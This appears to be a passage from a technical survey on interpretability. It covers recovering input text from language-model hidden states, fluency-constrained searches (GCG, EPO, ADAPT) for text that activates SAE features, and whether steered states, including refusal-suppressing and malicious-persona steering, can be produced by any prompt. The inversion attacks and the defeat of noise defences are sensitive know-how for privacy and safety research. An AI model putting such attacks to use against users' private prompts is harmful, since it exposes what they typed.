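If only the last position's state is available, the search can't confirm tokens one by one, and the worst case for 20 tokens is again about $10^{94}$ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. The published SipIt algorithm needs a state for every position, although Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes it as working from the last state. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, used trained networks to recover about half the tokens of 16-token texts from the last state alone.

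Even a complete set of states contains small errors. The same model can compute slightly different numbers for the same text depending on how many texts it processes at the same time. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing this batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and in no cases in 32-bit arithmetic. A search that requires exact equality could therefore reject the right token, which is why SipIt needs a tolerance in practice.

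SipIt can tolerate more error when states are farther apart. Its guarantee holds as long as the error at each position is smaller than $\Delta/2$. Nikolaou and colleagues measured last-token states for 100,000 prompts, and in Llama-3.1-8B the closest two were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. An error of 0.01 could therefore make some of these prompts indistinguishable at the first layer, but none at the last. However, later layers may contain larger numbers, which have larger rounding errors, so the advantage of using later layers is probably smaller than these distances suggest.

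SipIt also recovered all fifty 10-token prompts from each of two models with weights rounded to four bits, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This is evidence of robustness to noise only if the search compared the rounded model's states with those of the full-precision model. If the search ran the same rounded model, the right token would reproduce the states anyway.

Results on deliberately added noise seem to conflict. Thomas and colleagues reported in *Hidden No More* (2025) that their attack recovered prompts from hidden states almost perfectly and still worked against several noise-based defences. Bell trained an attack on whole sequences of GPT-2 states. It recovered 94 per cent of texts exactly from clean states, but none from states with added noise that was strongest in the coordinates that least affect the model's predictions.

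The results are compatible, because enough noise will defeat any search. But it is hard to add enough noise without making the states useless for their intended purpose. Bell tested 1,536 noise settings, and none kept both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. The attacker in those tests had an easier task than SipIt, because it only had to pick the original text from a large bank of candidates.

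Bell's experiments also show that ordinary distance can be the wrong test for a match. On Mistral-7B, noise concentrated in 128 directions cut the attacker's success to 7 per cent, while other kinds of noise with the same effect on predictions left it at 93 to 95 per cent. But an attacker who knew which directions contained the noise, and gave them less weight, succeeded every time. SipIt uses ordinary distance, so it could fail against concentrated noise where a weighted distance would succeed.

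An observer may learn only whether certain neurons were active. For this case, *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested candidate tokens in order of their probability under the language model and kept the first one that matched the observed pattern.

### Exact recovery and interpretation

Słowikowski and Majewski reasonably conclude that hidden states should get the same protection as the text itself. Exact recovery shows that the states determine the text, but it doesn't show which parts of the text the model uses.

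The injectivity theorem holds even for an untrained model with random weights, so SipIt should be able to recover text from a model that has learned nothing about language. Successful recovery therefore can't be evidence that a model has learned to represent any particular property of its input.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia and followed each one with the same unfinished sentence, about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy something. The most likely next word was always "dog", but the last-token states were all distinct. The closest two were 3.5 apart in the last layer of Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in that of Llama-3.1-8B. So the state identifies the passage even though the passage doesn't change the most likely next word. The passage may still slightly affect the probabilities of other words.

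Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states) fails, the information is still there. This follows from injectivity, at least when the numbers are precise enough. But the failure can still be informative, because the property may be hard to extract. A successful probe shows that information is available in a representation, but not that it has a causal effect, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes.

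Bell gives a formula that separates what a search can detect from what affects the next prediction. If two states differ by a small vector $\delta$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \,\delta ,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. SipIt's test uses only the length of $\delta$. Two texts can therefore be easy for a search to tell apart even though the model makes almost the same prediction after both.

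For each of ten models, Bell estimated the 128 directions in which small changes most affect the next token. These directions accounted for roughly as much of the distance between neighbouring texts as 128 random directions would. For Mistral-7B, whose states have 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 18 per cent. Most of the distance that helps a search distinguish texts seems to lie in less sensitive directions.

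Sensitivity to small changes still doesn't fully measure what the model uses. When Bell removed those 128 directions from a middle-layer state of Mistral-7B, the next-token distribution changed by only 0.06 nats. Keeping those directions and removing everything else changed it by several nats. The pattern was reversed in the GPT-2 models. Bell estimated the directions for the larger models, including Mistral-7B, from only 200 texts. Different halves of the sample gave different directions, so the exact set of 128 isn't reliable.

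## How is readable text found that strongly activates a feature?

A search for the text that produced given hidden states can stop when the states match, but a search that maximises a feature has no such end point. GCG keeps whatever tokens raise the feature's activation, and Cardoso and colleagues report that it usually ends with gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. This is expected because, by the bit counts given earlier, only about one 12-token string in 2<sup>123</sup> reads like prose.

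The usual way to keep the text readable is to penalise text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sets the weight of this penalty by hand for its baseline methods, using roughly the smallest value that made the prompts look more fluent.

### Searching at several levels of fluency

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) so that nobody has to choose the penalty in advance. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens and a feature of strength $f(t)$, the score is

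$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

where $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that the language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The term multiplied by $\lambda$ is the mean cross-entropy, so $\lambda$ is the price of one nat per token in units of activation. Suppose a swap raises the activation by 2 and the cross-entropy by 3. At $\lambda = 1$ the score falls by 1, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it rises by 0.5.

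The best price varies a lot between features, and it also depends on how much oddness a reader is willing to put up with. EPO therefore works with eight values of $\lambda$ at once. They run from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before, and the search keeps one text for each:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. Make 32 new versions of each text by swapping single tokens as GCG does, with the fluency term included in the gradient.
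3. Run the model on all 256 new texts. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the text with the highest score.
4. Every 30 rounds, restart. Draw a new $\lambda$ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the text that scores best at that value, and delete the other seven.
5. Stop after 300 rounds.

GCG is the special case with one text and $\lambda = 0$.

Step 3 selects a text for each of the eight values of $\lambda$ from the same pool, so a text evolved for high activation can be selected for a value that favours fluency. The same text can also be selected for several values. When Thompson and colleagues banned this, EPO did substantially worse, perhaps because some values were then left with their second- or third-best text.

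EPO restarts because, like GCG, it often gets stuck. Deleting seven texts sets the search back at first, since only one level of fluency remains, but within about ten rounds the new texts are typically much better than before at every level.

A full run tests 76,800 texts and takes about 200 seconds with Pythia-12B on one RTX A6000 graphics card. Thompson and colleagues didn't tune the settings systematically, and they warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text when the settings are poor. In their experience, shortlisting fewer than 512 tokens per position makes the search converge faster but leaves the text much less fluent. They also found that measuring cross-entropy with a larger model makes the texts easier to understand. The two models must share a tokenizer, because both gradients have to refer to the same tokens.

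### One frontier, from fluent to strange

A run produces a set of texts called a Pareto frontier. For each text on it, the search found no other that is both more fluent and more activating. Thompson and colleagues published the frontier below for a single neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B. The table gives mean cross-entropy, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity they list. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the range of $\lambda$ in which each text scores higher than the other six.

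| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Best when $\lambda$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 3.21 | above 15.4 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | 1.42 to 15.4 |
| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 0.74 to 1.42 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.13 | 0.57 to 0.74 |
| wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.30 | 4.61 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
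| naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.52 | 7.09 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | below 0.27 |

The first step replaces the final full stop with "m", which adds 2.38 to the activation and raises the text's cross-entropy by only 0.15 nats. The next three steps together add 1.03 to the activation and 1.25 nats to the cross-entropy. The step after that adds another 1.22 to the activation but raises the cross-entropy by 2.48 nats, which takes the text out of the range of ordinary writing. Slices of the Pile of the same length have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as ordinary.

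Comparing neighbouring texts on the frontier also gives a first idea of which tokens matter. "Jace" and "best" both disappear further down the table without any loss of activation, but the final "m" stays in every text that activates the neuron.

The eight values of $\lambda$ wouldn't select all seven texts. Some texts would be selected only with a $\lambda$ above 15.4 or between 0.49 and 0.57, and none of the eight values is in either range. The published frontier therefore probably includes texts that the search found and later dropped.

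Different random starts can give very different frontiers. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in layer 10, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single run can therefore end far below the highest activation the method can find. Later rounds may not close that gap, because much of their progress is in making the texts more fluent.

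### Is it better than looking through a corpus?

Researchers more often find activating text by running the model over a large corpus and keeping the passages with the highest activations. These passages are real text, so fluency is not a concern. Thompson and colleagues compared this method with EPO on 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. Their corpus search covered 100 million tokens of the Pile.

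With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest activations. When only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, the corpus search reached slightly higher activations, although the two distributions were broadly similar. EPO's clear lead on these random directions therefore depended on text that hardly anyone would write. But random directions may not be typical of the features researchers care about. For the layer-10 neuron with 60 runs, EPO texts activated the neuron more strongly than the best passages from 500 million tokens, by 1 to 1.5 units, even at a cross-entropy of 4.

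Saving compute is a stronger reason to use EPO when only a few features are of interest. Scanning a corpus takes the same compute whether one records a single feature or thousands, while EPO needs a new run for each. One run processes 76,800 texts of 12 tokens, or about 920,000 tokens, so scanning 100 million tokens takes about as much compute as 110 runs, ignoring EPO's backward passes. One run per feature is probably too few, given the spread over 60 runs. With five runs per feature, the two methods take equal compute at about 20 features by the same count.

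### From neurons to SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues tested neurons, next-token predictions and random directions, and suggested trying SAE latents next. Other researchers did so later in 2024 on GPT-2 small and the first-generation Gemma 2B. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable.

In Gemma, the fluency penalty often led the search to open its texts with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because the model gave them high probabilities at the very start of a text. Putting the standard chat header first solved the problem. Cross-entropy measures how probable a text is under one model, which can differ from how readable it is to a person.

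*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) sets up a larger test. The version presented at ICLR 2026 has 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, hand-picked to vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. For each latent, EPO started from three random 36-token pieces of web text and ran for 150 rounds with eight texts.

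They also proposed two variants of EPO that get around the limits of single-token swaps by changing many tokens at once.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current candidate texts, ranked by activation, without describing the latent. GPT-4o looks for what the top texts have in common and writes new ones. Some are grammatical paraphrases of the top texts, and others test different guesses about what triggers the latent. EPO then edits these new texts further.

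Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, and freezes each of the others with a probability of 25 per cent. LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens using the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest. In a 36-token text, this freezes nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, leaving about 20 for LLaDA to replace. The randomly frozen tokens help keep the text grammatical. The method needs a separate activation for each token, so it can't be used with a target that has only one value for the whole text.

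Both variants did slightly better than plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60 per cent of latents and a lower one on 37 per cent. EPO-Assist reached a higher activation on 57 per cent and a lower one on 38 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for its win rate runs from 47 to 66 per cent, so its advantage might be due to chance. The improvement was largest for latents that respond to many different words.

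Inpainting adds little running time. On Gemma 2 2B, one round of EPO takes about 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA takes 0.55 seconds, and a call to GPT-4o takes 6.8 seconds. Over 150 rounds, ten LLaDA calls would add about 3 per cent to the running time, and three GPT-4o calls would add about 13 per cent.

Graham and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write strongly activating texts without any search. They gave GPT-4o a written description of each latent, along with its top dataset examples, and asked for new texts. EPO did better on 97.3 per cent of latents. Some descriptions were misleading, which made GPT-4o's results worse but did not affect EPO. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might close some of the gap, but it would still depend on the description and examples being right.

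### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues built ADAPT to cope with GCG's noisy gradient estimate and its dependence on the starting text. It combines beam search with token swaps of the kind GCG makes:

1. Grow short texts by beam search in three separate groups, adding likely next tokens and keeping the texts that activate the latent most. Some additions go into the middle of a text, so that the search can also improve the words before the token that fires.
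2. Take the best texts from each group, whatever their length, as the starting population of ten.
3. At each round, choose with equal probability between gradient-ranked swaps and swaps sampled from the model's own predictions. The second kind needs no backward pass, so before those rounds ADAPT keeps 20 texts instead of ten.
4. Score every candidate on activation minus the current fluency penalty.
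5. Keep two texts from each group. Give the remaining places to the candidates that improved most on their own group's previous best, with a limit on how many places one group can take.
6. After 25 rounds, return the text with the highest activation.

The groups keep ten variants of one early success from filling the population, which could soon happen if all the texts competed for every place. A group with a weak text keeps its two places and may produce a better one later. Three groups can also give three independent examples of what activates a latent.

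ADAPT doesn't apply the fluency penalty at full strength from the start. At round $i$ the weight is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(i - i_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $i_{\text{mid}}$ is the round at which the weight is half its maximum and $s$ controls how suddenly it rises. Cardoso and colleagues used a maximum of 3. If $s$ were 0.5, the weight would be 0.05 eight rounds before the midpoint, 1.5 at the midpoint and 2.95 eight rounds after it. The penalty can also have a threshold, so that a text pays only for cross-entropy above a chosen level. The search can thus find strongly activating tokens first and make them more readable later.

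Cardoso and colleagues ran ADAPT and EPO on the same 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B on which they had compared GCG with BEAST. Each run took about 80 seconds on one NVIDIA A40. The table gives the comparisons that involve ADAPT or EPO:

| Methods compared | Higher activation more often | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | ADAPT | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | ADAPT | 78.6% |
| ADAPT and GCG | ADAPT | 70.4% |
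| EPO and GCG | GCG | 63.2% |
| EPO and BEAST | BEAST | 50.2% |

ADAPT's average activation ratio was about as high as the other methods' or higher in every layer tested. It probably improves on GCG and BEAST because it combines their two kinds of search, and those two methods tended to fail on different latents. It is unclear which part of ADAPT matters most, because Cardoso and colleagues don't report runs that remove the beam search, the groups or the mixed swaps one at a time.

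### Why GCG beats EPO in one test and loses in the other

In the same table, GCG beats EPO on 63.2 per cent of latents, but Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent. The two tests measured different things and gave GCG different amounts of computation.

Graham and colleagues counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit removes repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and the upper limit removes gibberish. GCG has no fluency term, and only 124 of its 306 texts fell within the range. For 22 of the 102 latents, none of its texts did. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation without considering fluency.

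A filter like this can by itself change which method does better. In another of Graham and colleagues' tasks, the search rewrites a sentence in a story to change the model's next word. EPO-Assist had a slightly stronger effect on average with GPT-4o as its helper than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini wrote more predictable text, and its version won 60 per cent of the time when only texts in the range from 3 to 9 counted.

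But the filter can't explain the whole difference. Graham and colleagues also report averages over all the texts, with no limit on fluency, and EPO's activation ratio is still higher, at 3.33 against 2.18 for GCG. EPO's average even includes the fluent, weakly activating texts at one end of each frontier, which should lower it.

The amount of computation probably explains much of the rest. Graham and colleagues treated GCG as EPO with a population of one, so EPO worked on eight texts at once and GCG on one. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six texts and 50 rounds. Their GCG optimised the six separately and reported the best, which helps a lot when runs from the same start can end far apart. Their EPO spread its six texts over penalties from 0.1 to 15, so only a few were optimised mainly for activation, and its shared selection tended to fill the population with closely related texts.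 It also ran for far fewer rounds than the 300 Thompson and colleagues used.

Another result from Graham and colleagues fits this explanation. When they maximised a latent's average activation over the whole text instead of its peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4 per cent of latents, even within the fluency limits. GCG produced 2,391 texts in that experiment and EPO 1,196, whereas when maximising the peak, GCG produced 306 and EPO 838. This evidence is only suggestive, because the target changed along with the number of texts.

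The tests also differed in smaller ways. Graham and colleagues used texts of 36 tokens and took the highest activation across all positions. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG texts of 10 tokens and EPO texts of 8 to 15 tokens, and took the activation at the last token only.

The 92.4 per cent win rate is also based on fewer latents than the size of the benchmark suggests. Graham and colleagues' detailed tables cover only the 102 latents from Gemma, and the main table of win rates matches them in all but one entry. The GCG comparison must also leave out the latents for which GCG had no text in range. EPO's 92.4 per cent of wins and 6.3 per cent of losses match 73 wins and 5 losses out of 79.

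When the text can be gibberish, several independent GCG runs seem better for finding the highest activation than one EPO run with the same total compute. The evidence for EPO is stronger when the text must be readable, but no published test compares the two methods with equal compute and the same fluency limit.

### What fluency costs

Penalising unreadable text should make the result easier to interpret. It might also help the search by steering it away from gibberish that no single swap can improve.

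Cardoso and colleagues tested the second idea by adding a fluency penalty to GCG, with a weight of 0.3, 1, 3 or 9, on 50 latents skewed towards difficult ones. Heavier penalties led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty seems to get in the way of the search. They held the weight constant throughout each run, so the result doesn't count against adding the penalty late, as ADAPT does. It gives a reason to do so, because ADAPT's early rounds, when the search is still looking for the right tokens, are nearly free of the penalty. As for the first reason, a weight of 1 made no clear difference to how well human raters could interpret GCG's texts.

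The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the feature. Suppose one text activates a latent to 100 with a cross-entropy of 8, and another activates it to 90 with a cross-entropy of 4. At $\lambda = 2$ they score 84 and 82, so the stranger text ranks first. If the latent's activations were a tenth as large, the same texts would score −6 and 1, and the more fluent text would rank first. Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy, and they note that other targets need rescaling. This is a practical problem in Gemma 2 2B, where the top dataset activations of SAE latents are typically much higher in later layers. Dividing each latent's activation by that of its top dataset example would put all latents on one scale, but it requires scanning a corpus first.

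Researchers also disagree about what counts as fluent. Graham and colleagues accept a cross-entropy of up to 9, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about one in 8,100 per token. Thompson and colleagues use a cutoff of 6. The text "naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m", at 7.09, would meet the first limit but not the second. The limits aren't directly comparable because the figures come from different models and text lengths, but text that meets the looser one may still be hard to read.

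Within a set of texts, cross-entropy seems to rank fluency well. Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the naturalness of 80 sentences from 0 to 5, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. The test doesn't show what cutoff separates natural sentences from unnatural ones, or whether a more natural sentence is more informative about the feature.

### Two latents at once, and other targets

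The search only needs a number to maximise, so the target can be a combination of features. Cardoso and colleagues looked for texts that activate two latents on the same token. A plain sum of the two activations wouldn't work well, since a search could raise one and ignore the other. They borrowed a different combination from the 2024 work on SAE latents:

$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10},$$

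where $a$ and $b$ are the two activations. The pairs (10, 10) and (19, 1) have the same sum, but this formula gives 10,240 for the first and about 4,970 for the second. With (20, 0), the score drops to 20.

One pair consisted of a latent for text about the Marvel films and another for text about magnets. For this pair, ADAPT found "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". "Stark magnet" covers both topics, because Tony Stark is Marvel's Iron Man. The text isn't fluent, but a reader who knows what the latents respond to can see why it activates both.

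Not every pair has a solution. If each latent fires only on its own small set of tokens, there may be no token that activates both. Cardoso and colleagues succeeded when one latent responded to a specific token and the other to a broad context. Two latents that respond to broad topics can also work, as in the pair above.

*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) applies the same kind of search to a whole set of latents, to find readable prompts that make a model adopt or drop a persona. Its SAEGA method calculates how much each latent's mean activation differs between texts that show the persona and texts that don't. It then sums the directions of the top latents, weighting each by that difference, so a latent that averages 5 on the first set and 1 on the second gets a weight of 4. Its RESGA method builds the direction from the hidden states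 without an SAE. Both methods start with random tokens and use gradients to search for text that is fluent and lies far along the direction. Fluency is useful here because people are meant to read and edit the text as a prompt.

Changing the target in these ways requires no training. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for discrete text optimisation, lists this as an advantage of search over language models trained to write such inputs. Those models need expensive training but can then handle many targets.

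There is little evidence yet on larger models. Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT only on Gemma 2 2B. Graham and colleagues included latents from Llama-3.1-8B in their benchmark, but their detailed results are for Gemma. The largest model in these comparisons is Pythia-12B, from the original EPO experiments, which didn't involve SAE latents. Every candidate text needs a forward pass, so the compute needed for a run will grow roughly in proportion to model size. It is unknown whether the searches would get stuck more or less often on larger models.

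## Does every target activation have a text that produces it?

When a search fails to reproduce a target activation, either the method is too weak or no text produces that target. A better method helps only in the first case. Whether the second case is possible depends on where the target came from.

### Targets from real runs and targets from arithmetic

A hidden state recorded while the model reads a sentence is reachable, because that sentence produces it. The search must use the same model and weights, along with any text that surrounded the sentence, such as a chat header. If the search then fails to reproduce the state, it has missed a text that exists.

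Researchers also make targets by arithmetic. For example, they can add a steering vector to a hidden state during a run to change the model's behaviour, which produces a steered state. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a common way to compute the vector, called difference of means, which subtracts the average last-token state of one set of prompts from that of a contrasting set. An average of hidden states can also be a target, as can an SAE latent's decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active.

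Some target vectors didn't come from running the model on a text, so there may be no text that produces them. A difference of means is a change between hidden states, and a decoder direction is one of several terms that add up to a hidden state. For these, searches usually look for a text whose hidden state has a large inner product with the vector, since it makes little sense to ask for a hidden state equal to it. A steered state or an average represents a complete hidden state, so a search can look for an exact match.

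### Why a steered state almost never has a text

Mishra and colleagues start their argument by observing that one could list all texts in order of length, because there are finitely many texts with any given number of tokens. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes the same observation about language model inputs. Each text produces one state per token at a given layer, so one could list all the reachable states too.

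The reachable states can be put in a list, so they have zero total volume in the space of vectors. For any ε > 0, we can put a ball of volume ε/2 around the first state, ε/4 around the second, ε/8 around the third, and so on. The balls have a total volume of at most ε, which can be as small as we like. A vector drawn from a Gaussian, or from any other distribution with a density, therefore has zero probability of equaling a reachable state.

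Adding a random steering vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$ produces another reachable state $h'$ only if $v$ is exactly $h' - h$. There is one such vector for each $h'$ on the list, so the probability of drawing any of them is again zero.

Real steering vectors aren't random. A difference of means depends on the model's weights $\Theta$, and so do the states it might hit. Mishra and colleagues therefore take the randomness from the initial weights. For two texts $s$ and $s'$, they define

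$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h_{s'}(\Theta) - (h_s(\Theta) + v(\Theta)) \rVert^2 ,$$

which is zero exactly when the steered state of $s$ equals the ordinary state of $s'$. This function is real-analytic, like the functions in the injectivity theorem. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a polynomial that isn't constantly zero has only finitely many roots. The proof therefore needs just one setting of the weights at which $g$ is positive.

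Mishra and colleagues construct a suitable set of weights for each case. For texts of the same length that end in different tokens, they set every weight to zero except the embeddings of those two tokens, which they place at right angles. Random initial weights then produce a match with probability zero. The earlier result on training extends this to trained models. Because there are only countably many texts to try, the probability that any of them matches is still zero.

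The construction assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrasting set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet this condition, but chat formats place the same special tokens in every prompt. For example, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) computes a steering vector from the state at the end-of-message token of each request. The result probably still holds in such cases. If every prompt in both sets ends in the same token, its embedding cancels in the subtraction, so $v$ is zero in the simple model above and $g$ is still positive.

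Someone could also choose $v$ to equal $h' - h$. Mishra and colleagues prove that the states then almost surely differ at the next position, because steering adds the same vector at every position. Suppose one text has the states (1, 2) and (4, 0) at consecutive positions, and another has (3, 3) and (5, 4). Adding (2, 1) to the first text's states turns (1, 2) into (3, 3), but it turns (4, 0) into (6, 1) instead of (5, 4).

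This result depends on keeping the vector fixed, because a different vector at each position could match the other text throughout. Fixed vectors also seem to imitate prompts poorly. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that popular steering methods are incompatible with what prompts do inside the model. Its method imitates prompts by estimating a separate strength for each position, and it steers more effectively.

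If a target activation has no text that produces it, the cause is the fixed set of tokens, not the layers that process them. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that a GPT-style Transformer can produce any set of hidden states if its inputs can be arbitrary vectors. Each sublayer adds a correction to its input, and normalisation keeps that correction within a fixed bound. Suppose, in one dimension, that the correction is always between −3 and 3 and the target is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10 and an input of 13 gives at least 10, so by continuity some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many dimensions. But token embeddings are isolated points, so there may be no text that matches the required input, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to prompts.

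### Attempts to find a text anyway

Mishra and colleagues looked for matching texts in three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one steering vector that controls refusal and another that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. They ran SipIt on the states at the steered layer and accepted a token if its distance from the target was about a tenth of the runner-up's. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states in all three models. With steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

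Failure at the first token rules out only one-token texts, which for Llama means about 128,000 candidates. SipIt assumes that the new text lines up with the original position by position, so it doesn't test longer texts that might reach the steered state at a later position. The theorem does cover those texts.

Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. In most cases, the result was exactly the original prompt. In one example, the prompt was a question about how to get ahead in a career quickly, and the model gave its usual, unsteered answer to the recovered text. The nearest tokens stayed close to the original prompt even under strong steering.

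Geometry offers a likely explanation. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the original token's state to another token's state, and let $\lambda$ be the steering strength. The other token is nearer to the steered state only if

$$2\lambda\, v \cdot \delta > \lVert \delta \rVert^2 .$$

In a high-dimensional space, $v$ and $\delta$ are usually almost at right angles. If $\delta$ has length 4 and its cosine with $v$ is 0.05, the added vector $\lambda v$ must be longer than 40 before the other token becomes the nearest. The original token can therefore stay nearest even though it lacks the property that steering added.

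Mishra and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt would bring the states closer to the steered ones. They put between 1 and 64 example questions in front of the prompt, each with the answer the model had given under steering, and compared the states at the positions of the original question and its steered answer. The states were closest to the steered ones with no examples. As they added examples, the distance grew in Llama and stayed nearly flat or rose slightly in the other models. With 32 or more examples, Llama's answers began to resemble steered ones in some respects, but its states were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

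Mishra and colleagues conclude that in-context examples and steering work through different mechanisms. They present this as evidence against *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which holds that both change the model's belief about which concept applies. But total distance can't settle the question. Suppose steering adds a vector $v$ of length 5, while the examples move the state by 3 in the same direction and by 8 at right angles to it. The distance to the steered state rises from 5 to about 8.2, even though the state has moved more than halfway along $v$. Measuring the movement along $v$ separately would be a better test.

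The paper's appendix reports three smaller attempts:

- Prefix tuning put up to 15 freely optimised vectors before the prompt. It didn't reproduce the steered answers, and neither did the real tokens nearest to those vectors. This is compatible with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, which requires control over every input vector, including those of the original prompt.
- GEPA, a method that evolves prompts over many rounds, typically produced prompts that quoted part of the steered answer and asked the model to repeat it. Neither the answers nor the states matched.
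- Llama could copy a steered answer word for word when the prompt contained it, but its states at those positions still differed from the steered ones.

These attempts aimed to reproduce the steered answer, not the steered state directly. The paper doesn't report searching over texts of different lengths, with a method such as GCG, to minimise the distance to that state.

### How close can a text come?

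Exact equality is a strict requirement, and a zero probability of meeting it doesn't rule out a close match. If someone steers at a single layer, the steered state there is exactly $\lambda \lVert v \rVert$ away from the original prompt's state, so the nearest reachable state is at most that far away. If $\lambda$ were a millionth of its usual value, the theorem would still hold, but the original prompt would match the steered state almost perfectly. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

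Like the injectivity proof, the theorem assumes unlimited precision. At 16 bits per number, once texts are longer than about 1,931 tokens, there are more possible texts than values that a hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B can take, and the model accepts much longer texts. There are therefore enough texts to produce every state on a real computer, but counting alone can't show that they do, because they may produce only a tiny share of the possible values. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover quantised models, but they repeated the tests on a four-bit version of Llama and again found no match.

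Whether a near match is good enough depends on how the difference affects later layers. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that states gradually become less valid as stronger steering pushes them further from the region of ordinary states. A less valid state is one that the rest of the network processes less reliably.

Finlayson and colleagues tested how models process artificial hidden states drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Real states generally grew in length from layer to layer, while the artificial ones tended to shrink at many layers. At the best layers, this difference alone distinguished the real state from the artificial one in at least 96 per cent of random pairs. So a vector can match the mean and covariance of real states without being much like a state that text produces.

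But the difference faded as the artificial states passed through more layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese by adding the difference between the two languages' average states at layer 16. The most likely next token was then Chinese in 59 per cent of cases, and clearly not Chinese in 17 per cent. In their account, steering moves a state into a region that also contains states produced by Chinese text, and the following layers move nearby states closer together. A text could therefore be a useful match for a steered state if later layers process the two states similarly, even though the states are never equal.

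### Why aligning with a direction is easier

Thompson and colleagues used a much looser target, a large inner product, when they compared EPO with a corpus search on random directions. Some directions are easier to align with than others, so they also measured 1,024 random token strings for each direction and expressed every result as a number of standard deviations above those strings' mean.

EPO far exceeded the random strings at every layer, though by less in the middle layers. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching 7.5 standard deviations by random sampling would take around a trillion draws, though the Gaussian formula gives a figure closer to 30 trillion. EPO's most fluent texts within three standard deviations of its best result had about the same cross-entropy as ordinary text.

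An alignment of 7.5 standard deviations still leaves the hidden state far from the target direction. A normalised state of 5,120 numbers, each typically about 1 in size, has a length of about 72. If the target vector has length 1 and one standard deviation of alignment is also about 1, the cosine between the state and the target is roughly 7.5/72, or 0.10. That puts them about 84 degrees apart, with only about 1 per cent of the state's squared length along the target.

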